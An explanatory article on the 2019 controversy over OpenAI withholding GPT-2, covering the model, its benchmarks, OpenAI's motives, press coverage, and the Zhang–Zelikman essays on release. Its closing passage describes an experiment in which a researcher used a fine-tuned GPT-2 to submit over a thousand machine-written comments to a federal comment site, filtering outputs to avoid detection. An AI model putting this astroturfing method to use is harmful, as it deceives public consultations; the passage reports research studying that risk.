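# r/MachineLearning and the debate over OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019

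## What OpenAI announced and what it held back

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues text by predicting the next word. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Machine-learning researchers argued about that decision for months on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning, on Twitter and in essays.

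r/MachineLearning is a discussion board for people who work in the field. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an entry in a directory of online communities, describes it as a forum for data scientists and machine-learning engineers and puts its membership in 2026 at about 3.1 million. Beginners and people with career questions get directions to other boards.

These practitioners expected research to come with its code. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* dates from 2000, when its founders wanted a journal that anyone could read free on the web. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites two later signs of the same attitude: a backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which charges for access, and pressure from leading conferences on authors to release code and data. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*,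 an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains the scientific purpose of releasing code and models. Code lets other people rerun an experiment. No written description of a model is as complete as the model itself, so outsiders need a copy to check its makers' claims. Researchers call putting a model's code and contents online for anyone to download "open-sourcing".

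### The model

GPT-2 is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run and adapt the model, which is why the 2019 argument was mostly about them.

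In symbols, the model treats the probability of a text as a product of next-word predictions:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Strictly, each s is a word or part of one. To generate text, a program picks the next word at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of the laboratory's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they wanted training data from web pages that people had already found worth reading, so they collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least three "karma", the site's points for approval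 by other users. This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText.

OpenAI trained four models of different sizes on the same dataset. It later found that it had miscounted their parameters, so two sets of parameter counts appear in the literature. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI published at the end of the episode, gives the corrected counts.

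| Parameters as announced | Parameters as corrected | Perplexity, WikiText-103 | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Weights on 14 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 37.50 | 35.13 | published |
| 345 million | 355 million | 26.37 | 15.60 | withheld |
| 762 million | 774 million | 22.05 | 10.87 | withheld |
| 1,542 million | about 1.5 billion | 17.48 | 8.63 | withheld |

By OpenAI's own measurements, the model it released was much weaker than the one it kept. Its perplexity was about twice as high on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and about four times as high on LAMBADA, a set of passages in which a reader needs a long stretch of context to guess the last word. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each word that actually occurred,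 or exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model that always split its probability equally among twenty words, one of them correct, would score 20.

The largest model set records on seven of the eight datasets in the paper without being trained on them, but the margins varied widely. Lower scores are better, and GPT-2 beat the previous best of 18.3 on WikiText-103 by less than one point. Its improvement was much larger on LAMBADA, where the previous best was 99.8. On the eighth dataset, the One Billion Word Benchmark, GPT-2 scored 42.16, much worse than the record of 21.8. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the benchmark's shuffling of sentences, which destroys any long-range structure.

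People remembered GPT-2 for its prose. The best-known sample began with two human-written sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news report. It named the species "Ovid's Unicorn", mistakenly gave the animals four horns, and introduced a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who had come across the valley with several companions. Shevlane points out that the model had learned what a scientist working in the Andes might be called and where he might be employed.

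OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen its samples by hand, though it thought them fairly representative. It also said that getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but results could be poor on technical or obscure subjects. The model also sometimes repeated itself, drifted off topic or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

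Users could also specialise the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI fine-tuned a version on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews for a given product category and star rating. VentureBeat, one of the outlets to which OpenAI gave early access, requested a five-star review of a phone and got a convincing but muddled mix of praise for the phone and complaints about its battery and ear buds.

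### What went out and what stayed in

On 14 February OpenAI published the technical paper, the smallest of the four models, and the sampling code, which makes a trained model produce text. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code.

The withheld weights would have let outsiders use the full model at once, while the dataset and training code would have made it cheaper to build an equivalent from scratch, which researchers call replication. OpenAI listed the training code among the things it was not releasing, but Shevlane describes its online repository as holding some of what one needs to train GPT-2. Both may be right, since code that runs a model has to define the network's structure, and a training program needs that too. The repository carried a standard open-source licence with an added request that people use GPT-2 responsibly and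 label the text they made with it. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce this. An early copy of the repository that DAGsHub preserves also includes a file of raw samples from the full model, so outsiders could read unselected output even though they could not generate any themselves.

OpenAI named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of others online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The list was a forecast, and parts of it had little evidence behind them. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later conceded this in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that the team had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment to support the item on impersonation.

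OpenAI described its decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a person who discovers a flaw in a program tells those who can repair it before telling the public. It fits GPT-2 only loosely, because publishing a software flaw does little harm once the vendor has patched it, but no patch could make people less ready to believe well-written text. OpenAI seems to have had a broader group in mind than those who could make repairs. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted on the day of the announcement, it spoke of helping journalists and policymakers to understand and verify what it had done.

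"We are not sure that it is the right decision today," OpenAI wrote of the restriction, adding that AI researchers would have to face the question of what to publish sooner or later. It also admitted that other groups had the skill to reproduce the model. It thought the restriction would initially reduce the number of organisations able to do so and allow time for a discussion.

OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but gave no schedule for releasing the rest. It did not use the term "staged release", which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later while watching for misuse, until an update in May. Shevlane notes that the February decision looked at first like a partial release, with only a hint that OpenAI might revisit it. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had chosen a staged process over a full release in February,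 which made the plan sound more definite than it had in the original post.

### How the decision came about

The idea was about a year old. In February 2018 a group drawn largely from Oxford and Cambridge, together with OpenAI staff, had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report observed that the norms of machine learning "strongly point towards openness" and raised the possibility of withholding or delaying some findings for security reasons, as computer-security researchers already did with dangerous exploits. It suggested assessing risks before publication, or sharing some results only with selected organisations. OpenAI's post on the report, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), repeated both suggestions. The report also warned that misuse should not become an excuse for closing research further than necessary, for instance where the real motive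 was commercial competition, and asked anyone who adopted such practices to give reasons in public.

Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a Charter, a statement of principles, which said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted this line in the GPT-2 announcement. It had therefore told the field in advance that it expected to publish less, but not when this would happen or what kind of model it would affect.

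The account of how a general expectation became a decision about this model comes mainly from interviews Shevlane conducted between 2019 and 2021. His main source is a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron. Staff played with GPT-2 as it trained during 2018, and its output alarmed some of them. Cameron recalled people saying "don't release this before the midterms", the American elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, he sat in an airport generating fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for his colleagues, noting how many tries each had taken. He thought the samples frightened people more than anything before. This is the memory of one participant, who had a decision to defend, but it agrees with what OpenAI told VentureBeat at the time, that a "rough consensus within the organization" held the results to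 be different in kind from earlier ones and easier to misuse.

Worry about GPT-2 itself was only part of OpenAI's reason for withholding it. Cameron told Shevlane that the decision was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the default and see what followed. He reasoned that progress was fast, and that if laboratories did not start changing their publication habits while doing so still looked faintly ridiculous, they would be unable to change them in five years, when it would matter a great deal. A second member of the policy team agreed that there was some symbolism in the decision.

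OpenAI acknowledged this motive publicly, but in milder terms. The announcement presented the decision as a case study for the whole field. Miles Brundage, another member of the policy team, was blunter in an interview that he, Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell recorded on the day of the release, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He said that other laboratories had withheld results before, but that OpenAI was doing so openly, because of concerns about misuse, and was trying to make that an explicit norm. The importance of the precedent within OpenAI became public only later.

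The announcement did not mention Google. On 29 January 2019, sixteen days before the release, Google researchers published a post on Transformer-XL, a model design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and concluded that Google was working towards the same capability and would not attach any unusual release policy to it. "We should try and frame this," he remembered thinking. The expectation was a reason both for and against withholding GPT-2. If a much larger company was about to develop the same capability, OpenAI could not hope to delay the technology for long, but it could still be the first to describe machine-written text as a problem if it announced quickly.

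Clark has since added another reason. OpenAI had begun studying how language models improve as they grow, and its staff were also thinking about the stronger models they could build by enlarging GPT-2. The 2019 paper included curves showing that performance rose with model size, but in the announcement OpenAI justified the withholding by what people might do with systems like GPT-2.

By 2025 the company was describing its motives differently again. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented the GPT-2 decision as a product of its old belief that artificial general intelligence, AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work, would arrive in one sudden jump. On that belief, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". On this account, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 mainly to prepare for more powerful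 systems, not because of the danger GPT-2 itself posed. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had left the company by then, accused it of "rewriting history". According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, his view was that OpenAI had released the model in stages, with no more caution than the situation required.

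## The charge of hype and the defence of caution

Published accounts record very little of what people wrote about GPT-2 on r/MachineLearning. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the AI magazine The Gradient, named Twitter and Reddit as places of the debate in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), and included an image captioned "Classic Reddit snark". In *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe wrote of "a particular kind of hatred" that had spilled onto both sites. Neither named a subreddit. The better-documented remarks come from blogs, Twitter and interviews. They show which arguments were circulating in February 2019, but not how opinion divided on r/MachineLearning.

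Much of the reaction was mockery. James Vincent's report for The Verge, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), described a running joke in which researchers announced amazing breakthroughs that were unfortunately too dangerous to share. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reproduced the tweet.

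There were serious complaints too. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, summarised what he was hearing from academics who worked on language. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that most of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype.

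### Was GPT-2 an ordinary step?

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, found GPT-2 "interesting but not surprising". In a long blog post, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (Lipton, 2019), he wrote that it was the kind of result he would expect within a month or two from any of tens of equally strong laboratories. He listed the models that had led up to it. In 2018 one group had released ELMo and Google had released BERT, both large networks that learned from large amounts of text and then helped with other language tasks. In December another Google team had trained a similar network on piano music, and Lipton was surprised by how coherent its long pieces were.

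Shevlane quotes a Twitter user who made the same complaint. The user wrote that GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 was only 0.8 lower than the previous record, then added "So it's dangerous now" and an upside-down smiley.

The number was right, but it came from one of GPT-2's narrowest wins. The Wikipedia benchmark scores a model on every word, including many that anyone could guess from the few words before. LAMBADA scores it only on the final words of passages, chosen because a person needs at least 50 words or so of context to guess them. LAMBADA is therefore closer to measuring what impressed people about the unicorn story, which was that the model kept to its subject for paragraphs.

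The two gains are easier to compare as probabilities, since perplexity is the reciprocal of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the right word.

| Test | Previous best | GPT-2 | Average probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 | rose from 5.5% to 5.7% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | 8.63 | rose from 1.0% to 11.6% |
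| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.23% | 63.24% | not applicable |

On this evidence GPT-2 was barely better than its rivals at Wikipedia and more than ten times better at LAMBADA. Both comparisons, though, were between models trained on different data. The rivals on WikiText-103 had been trained on articles from the same collection, while OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so even a gain of 0.8 was respectable. But GPT-2 had been trained on far more text. In *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, a newsletter of March 2019, Ruder advised taking the records "with a large portion of salt" because earlier models had generally been trained only on each benchmark's own data.

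The LAMBADA figure overstates GPT-2's advance more. The perplexity record that GPT-2 broke dated from 2016, before researchers invented the Transformer, the network design GPT-2 uses. Even the small version that OpenAI released beat that record easily, so part of the gain was already available to everyone.

Accuracy, the share of last words a model gets exactly right, rose by only four points. Radford and colleagues needed a filter to reach that result. It excluded words that seldom end a sentence, and GPT-2 scored 52.66% without it. The previous best model had a different aid, because it could choose only from words already in the passage.

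Some people suspected that GPT-2 was repeating memorised templates, though there was good evidence against this. When Radford and colleagues excluded every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with the training data, GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 8.6 to 8.7. Lowe pointed to another of their checks, which found that GPT-2's own writing shared less wording with the training data than a sample of human text did.

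The defenders of GPT-2 cared about whether a reader would take the model's prose for a person's, which no benchmark in the paper measured. Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had built dialogue systems, had searched through his own model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He agreed that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm, but he doubted that a colleague shown the unicorn story a day before the announcement would have believed a machine had written it.

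Howard also conceded that there was no algorithmic leap, but he thought the "nothing to see here" response missed the point. In his view, the hard part of a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all. He had helped develop the methods behind language models and had warned about their misuse for some time, but people outside the field took notice only when OpenAI showed them the results. A reader of Lipton's blog, who directed a centre for communication research at Northwestern University, suggested that specialists had lost sight of how much the output had improved in five years.

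The critics were right that GPT-2's method was not new, but OpenAI had not claimed that it was. OpenAI did claim that the model produced text samples of "unprecedented quality". The defenders were right about the quality of the output, and few critics produced a better sample.

### Publicity and the press

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet that Vincent quotes. Lipton reports that she accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. He thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and the fake articles might really have alarmed them. But he wrote that OpenAI also had a history of using its blog to draw attention to immature work. His example was a New York Times story about OpenAI's finding, which he considered obvious, that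 a system given the wrong objective will learn unwanted behaviour.

Lipton suspected that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage, since the big stories appeared at the same moment as its post. OpenAI had indeed done so, emailing selected journalists in advance under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time), according to The Next Web. Technology companies do this routinely, but the content of this pitch was unusual. Clark, the policy director, explained it in the interview with 80,000 Hours by comparing OpenAI to the maker of a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers "would not lead their press strategy with" the leak, he said, but OpenAI roughly had. Journalists thought that the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped that offering them a story about risk would lead to a better discussion.

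So OpenAI did deliberately seek publicity about the danger. Clark's explanation leaves open only whether OpenAI wanted the attention for the problem or for itself, and those motives are hard to separate.

The coverage was not the discussion Clark had hoped for. The Guardian's headline told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse", and Wired's called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public". Another headline that Vincent quotes credited the model to Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board the year before, and called it "so powerful it must be kept locked up". OpenAI's announcement was milder and did not call the model "dangerous". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought, although she found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike.

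Critics disagreed about who was to blame for this. Delip Rao, a specialist in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that OpenAI had primed the press with its own narrative and that the embargo had made the distortion worse. The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and the journalists. Half of OpenAI's email was about one system and half was about the ethics of releasing such systems in general, and the journalists had conflated the two. Brundage, of OpenAI's policy team, largely accepted this. He told Vincent that OpenAI had meant to describe both GPT-2 and a broader class of systems, and "should have been more precise on that distinction". He also said that OpenAI had warned journalists that the model sometimes failed, and had hoped they would report the failures they saw. Some did, but fewer than OpenAI had expected.

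The press briefing caused a separate grievance, because journalists had tried the full model and researchers had not. Matt Gardner, who worked on language processing, tweeted on 19 February that he knew of no researcher who had seen it, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, similarly wrote that nobody could say how advanced or frightening the model really was, because OpenAI had shown it to reporters without at least bringing them together with outside experts. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks, and the announcement thanks several academics for comments on drafts, but OpenAI does not seem to have offered academics the access to the model that it gave reporters.

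Lowe examined the question of motive more carefully than most of the accusers. He noted that OpenAI cared about its public image, had asked journalists to write about its work, and as a non-profit could expect publicity to bring in donations. On how anyone could know that money and influence were not its main aims, he wrote, "The short answer is: we don't." He disclosed that he had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, and he was inclined to trust the people involved because he knew many of them. His stronger argument was that even if OpenAI was driven by greed or hype, researchers were building things that people would sooner or later use to do harm, and they needed to decide beforehand how to handle such work.

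Brundage's colleague Askell defended the decision as honest. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was uncomfortable releasing the model and was saying so, which let people who disagreed see its reasoning. Some researchers would have preferred OpenAI to say less. One argued on Twitter that Google-owned DeepMind could have made a similar fuss about WaveNet, its program for generating realistic speech, and had acted more responsibly by not doing so. Lowe disagreed, arguing that although some company laboratories reviewed their research before releasing it, outsiders did not know what standards they applied.

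In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had taken a quieter approach and stopped publishing its work by default. Vincent contrasted this with OpenAI, which was trying to engage with the wider public even as it limited the release. OpenAI needed some publicity to set a precedent, since other laboratories could not follow a policy they had not heard of, but the publicity did not have to begin with reporters.

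### Could outsiders check the danger?

The EFF thought OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. Rao told Vincent that the lab had not spent enough time "proving it was actually dangerous". Ruder thought a discussion of malicious use was worth having, but that nobody outside OpenAI could supply the evidence for it without the model.

Lowe thought OpenAI had done reasonably well by the standards of the field. It had published hundreds of raw samples and stated how many tries each of its featured samples had taken, which he had rarely seen in other papers, including his own. He still wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried before choosing the ones it displayed. Good samples from a few chosen prompts would be weaker evidence than those from prompts chosen at random.

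Rao's main objection was that the quality of the writing seldom holds back people who produce fake news, because they mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories. Spam filters look at signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity as well as the text. If he was right, a better text generator would give fake news producers and spammers little help.

Lowe was concerned about quantity. He granted that people could already write fake articles and that governments employed thousands of people to post comments. But he argued that a program that wrote unlimited human-quality text would let groups with less money run campaigns of the same size, and let governments run bigger ones. He expected these campaigns to work because people are swayed by how many others seem to hold a view, even a foolish one. He also thought that short machine-written texts would be hard to detect. His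 argument assumed a program that wrote as well as a person, and he explicitly set aside whether GPT-2 did. Rao was talking about the text generators and spam filters of 2019. They could both be correct, which would be a reason to prepare for later models but not much reason to withhold GPT-2.

### Would withholding achieve anything?

OpenAI had admitted that others could reproduce GPT-2. An assistant professor at New York University, whom Shevlane quotes from press coverage without naming, was confident that one person with enough computing power could do it "within a month or two". Lipton gave the same estimate and asked what withholding the model could then achieve. A commenter on his blog replied that OpenAI had already answered this by saying it hoped only to buy a little time and start a discussion. Lipton wrote back that trying to address a question was not the same as answering it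 convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious discussion.

Howard worked out what a copy would cost. OpenAI had trained the earlier GPT for a month on eight graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour:

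$7.34 × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ $5,300 per server per month

Howard estimated that ten servers would cost about $50,000, and he doubled this to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000. Shevlane later put the computing cost at between $25,000 and $50,000, so Howard's guess was about right.

Howard and Lipton agreed that someone might copy GPT-2 in as little as a couple of months, but only Howard thought so short a delay was worth having. In fact, six months passed before anyone published a model of the same size. Howard compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack in computer security, in which an attacker exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He was reluctant to make such surprises normal in AI.

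The EFF used a comparison with computer security to argue the opposite. It pointed out that responsible disclosure ends with the public knowing everything, and that OpenAI had given no date or plan for full disclosure. It also argued that the risk would grow as powerful organisations built their own versions. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) later questioned how far such comparisons hold, and suggested that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security.

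Anandkumar objected that the delay would hinder the wrong people. She told Vincent that a government running a propaganda campaign could easily afford to rebuild GPT-2, but most academics could not. Howard shared this worry. He thought the most likely abuser was a foreign power willing to spend $100,000 on swaying an election, and the only practical defence he could see was for many people to use the same tools to spot disinformation and counter it. People who could not afford a copy would be unable to help, and they would still not understand the technology.

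The EFF feared that, in the longer term, other companies would follow OpenAI if it made secrecy respectable. Companies already had reasons to keep their data and code private, and the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. Google had released BERT less than six months earlier, and much other research had already built on it. The EFF asked OpenAI to give at least academics access to the full model.

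Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the drawbacks for researchers and was considering inviting more people to test the model. He argued for waiting because OpenAI could publish the weights later if its fears proved exaggerated, but could never take them back. Clark gave Vincent the example of face-swapping software. Its makers had released it openly, and people soon used it to make pornography of others without their consent. The difficulty of reversing a release is a good reason to pause, but it does not determine how long the pause should last.

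Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding. "Those both sound like bad outcomes to me," he wrote. He had also found that few critics engaged with what OpenAI's researchers had written about misuse, which may be one reason he tried to make the case for release himself.

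Some people who sympathised with OpenAI's caution still criticised how it handled the release. Lowe was unsure whether GPT-2 warranted such care, but was glad that OpenAI had raised the subject. OpenAI had invited comments by email, but he thought the discussion should be public and held in "a venue that is not Twitter". He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before releasing their work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later credited OpenAI with encouraging a public debate, but wanted future laboratories to consider harms beyond deliberate misuse and bias.

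The two sides soon talked at greater length. In late February, Askell and Brundage joined Anandkumar and two other outside specialists for a live discussion, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). Brundage still defended the decision as "broadly" right. He told Vincent that the test was whether it had helped OpenAI deal better with such problems in future. OpenAI could pass that test even if GPT-2 was harmless, so the test was unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted to use the model.

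### Claims of danger and claims of credit

Shevlane offers an explanation for why so many researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast. A laboratory that withholds a model has to point to something the model can do that others cannot, because withholding it would be pointless if people could already download a model that did the same. Researchers also earn credit for being first to build a machine with a powerful new ability, so when OpenAI warned that GPT-2 posed a new danger, it also implied that it had achieved something new.

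OpenAI's audience quickly noticed that its statement about risk implied a breakthrough. Progress in machine learning usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, so it is hard to say which paper made the difference. Many university researchers already believed that company laboratories received more than their share of citations because they were better at marketing their work. To them, the statement looked like an attempt to claim a breakthrough that belonged to the whole field. This would explain why someone answered a warning about fake news with a benchmark score. The 0.8 on WikiText-103 had little to do with whether GPT-2 could deceive people, but it was a fair reply to a laboratory that seemed to be claiming too much credit.

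## Two essays in The Gradient, for and against release

Within about two weeks of the announcement, Hugh Zhang had turned the case for release into a general argument about how societies defend themselves against new technologies. Zhang, a researcher in Stanford's language-processing group and an editor at The Gradient, agreed with OpenAI that people might misuse GPT-2, but he did not think withholding it would protect anyone.

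### Zhang's argument

Zhang sorted technologies that people can misuse into two classes. Destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons and atom bombs, do physical harm. Deceptive technologies, such as Photoshop, face-swapping software and even the printing press, affect people's minds. He thought society had to restrict access to the most dangerous destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. In his view, a researcher's silence would not be enough, because others would repeat the discovery within months or years, so someone also had to control materials such as uranium.

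He argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. He had read about artificial speech, for example, so he would doubt a recording of Barack Obama speaking Chinese. He concluded that the best defence was to publicise the technology as widely as possible.

Zhang's main evidence was Photoshop. Stalin had his enemies erased from historical photographs at a time when few people knew that photographs could be faked. Some thirty years after Photoshop appeared, high-school students could do the same, and society was "relatively unscathed". Zhang attributed this to everyone knowing about Photoshop. This is a single case with other possible explanations. Stalin also controlled the newspapers and could punish doubters, so public ignorance of photo editing was only part of why his forgeries worked.

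Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be dangerous. Besides the four horns, he noticed that the unicorn story described a mystery of "almost two centuries", although the prompt had announced a new discovery. He objected to the prompt because readers of a story about English-speaking unicorns may mistake an error for part of the fantasy. Simple rule-following programs could already write grammatical nonsense in the style of postmodern essays or mathematics papers, so fluent sentences proved little. He concluded that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

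Zhang cited a collection of raw samples to support this reading, but he linked to the wrong page. Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, pointed this out. Zhang revised the essay and added a correction at the end, acknowledging that the raw samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories" than he had thought.

The correction weakens his premise that GPT-2 was too incoherent to misuse. The unicorn story still contradicts itself, but if ordinary output was nearly as good as the showcase, someone who wanted fakes would not have to discard many samples. The claim about public awareness does not depend on sample quality, but the argument relies more on it once GPT-2 looks less harmless.

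Zhang gave three reasons to publish the full model as well as the results. The first was speed, since researchers who can download earlier work do not have to rebuild it. Like the EFF, he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. The second was public awareness. Few people outside the field read OpenAI's blog, but artists had used open-source software to make a portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars, and a website that showed endless invented faces had become popular. Dynamically Typed's *#8*, a newsletter issue from early March whose author thought Zhang had "the best take", added the example of a game in which players guess which of two faces is real. The third was that others could check the work. Zhang thought nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, given its reputation, but that less honest laboratories might take advantage if the field stopped expecting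 proof.

Zhang was less absolute than his essay's title suggests. He thanked OpenAI for starting a discussion of research ethics that the field needed, and said it had been right to raise the question of misuse. He accepted a short delay between the paper and the code for particularly dangerous deceptive technologies, to give the public time to absorb the news before a quick attacker could act. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to a specific release date in the near future, which it had not done.

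### Zelikman's reply

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The exchange was friendly, and Zelikman thanked Zhang, among others, for feedback.

Like Lowe, Zelikman was concerned about quantity, and he worried most about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Organisations could already do this cheaply with programs that varied a template, but the results were easy to spot. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received millions of template comments in favour of repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, which were recognisable by their similar wording. Zelikman thought that a model like GPT-2 could write comments as varied as those written by people, as cheaply as a template program.

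The flaws Zhang had found hardly mattered for this purpose, because a two-sentence comment has little room to contradict itself. Zelikman thought fake news did not need to be consistent either, and only had to repeat roughly what the headline claimed.

He rejected the comparison with Photoshop because people use photographs mostly to support what they say in words. Someone who distrusts a picture can still look for a written account. People tell each other almost everything through language, so they would have much less to fall back on if they came to distrust text.

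Zelikman compared Zhang's advice to learning to live underwater because nobody can stop the flood, and he considered how people might adapt. Websites could verify every user, but Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its accounts, many people valued their anonymity, and users could sell verified accounts. Readers could choose to trust only people they knew, but that would produce echo chambers and make open forums unworkable. Sites could also demand longer posts, but few people want to write them, and better models would soon be able to imitate them. He expected that Reddit, where most people post under invented names, would be "basically flooded" if anyone published a complete model.

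Zelikman conceded that awareness was crucial to countering a technology, and he thought OpenAI should give the model to some non-profit institutions under contract. He also agreed with the critics that a copy would probably appear within months and that rich organisations could build their own. Withholding then had the narrower purpose of giving lawmakers and researchers some time to respond.

He thought everyone in the field had a responsibility to try to prevent misuse, and that senior researchers should teach this to newcomers. He suggested that institutional review boards, the committees that protect the human subjects of experiments, might take on some of the work. But he did not expect the field to regulate itself, since some organisation would eventually do anything that was legal and profitable. He wanted international agreements on the use of such models, and legal accountability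 for companies that released them negligently. He considered GPT-2 a low-stakes case to start with.

Zelikman was closer to Zhang on timing than the titles of their essays suggest. He would probably have favoured a fixed delay of some months if he had believed that the law and the field could deal with the problem in that time, but he did not think anyone knew what date to set. Zhang wanted a date so that OpenAI would have to keep its word.

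### Does awareness protect people?

Everyone in this argument wanted a more sceptical public, but they disagreed about how much scepticism could achieve. OpenAI itself had written that people would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online".

Zhang's examples all involved unlikely things. People who know about photo editing doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear partly because the scene is improbable. They have less reason to doubt a stranger's comment opposing a regulation, because the comment is plausible and plain text has no shadows or edges to inspect.

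Weiss tested readers on this kind of text in 2019 and reported the results in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. He used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February, and fine-tuned it on public comments about earlier changes to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In October his program submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposal from Idaho, 55.3% of the 1,810 the government received. He later withdrew them. He then asked 108 people to sort a sample of comments into human and machine-written. They knew that a bot had written some of them, had passed a test on more obvious examples, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

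Weiss had improved the model's results by reading 2,082 of its comments and discarding about half. He also kept the comments short, because longer text was more likely to reveal that a program had written it. Comments on government proposals tend to be formulaic, so the same readers might have been better at spotting machine-written news stories. Still, sorting two thousand short comments is a small job for anyone running a campaign, and Weiss succeeded with a much weaker model than the one Zhang had judged too incoherent to misuse.

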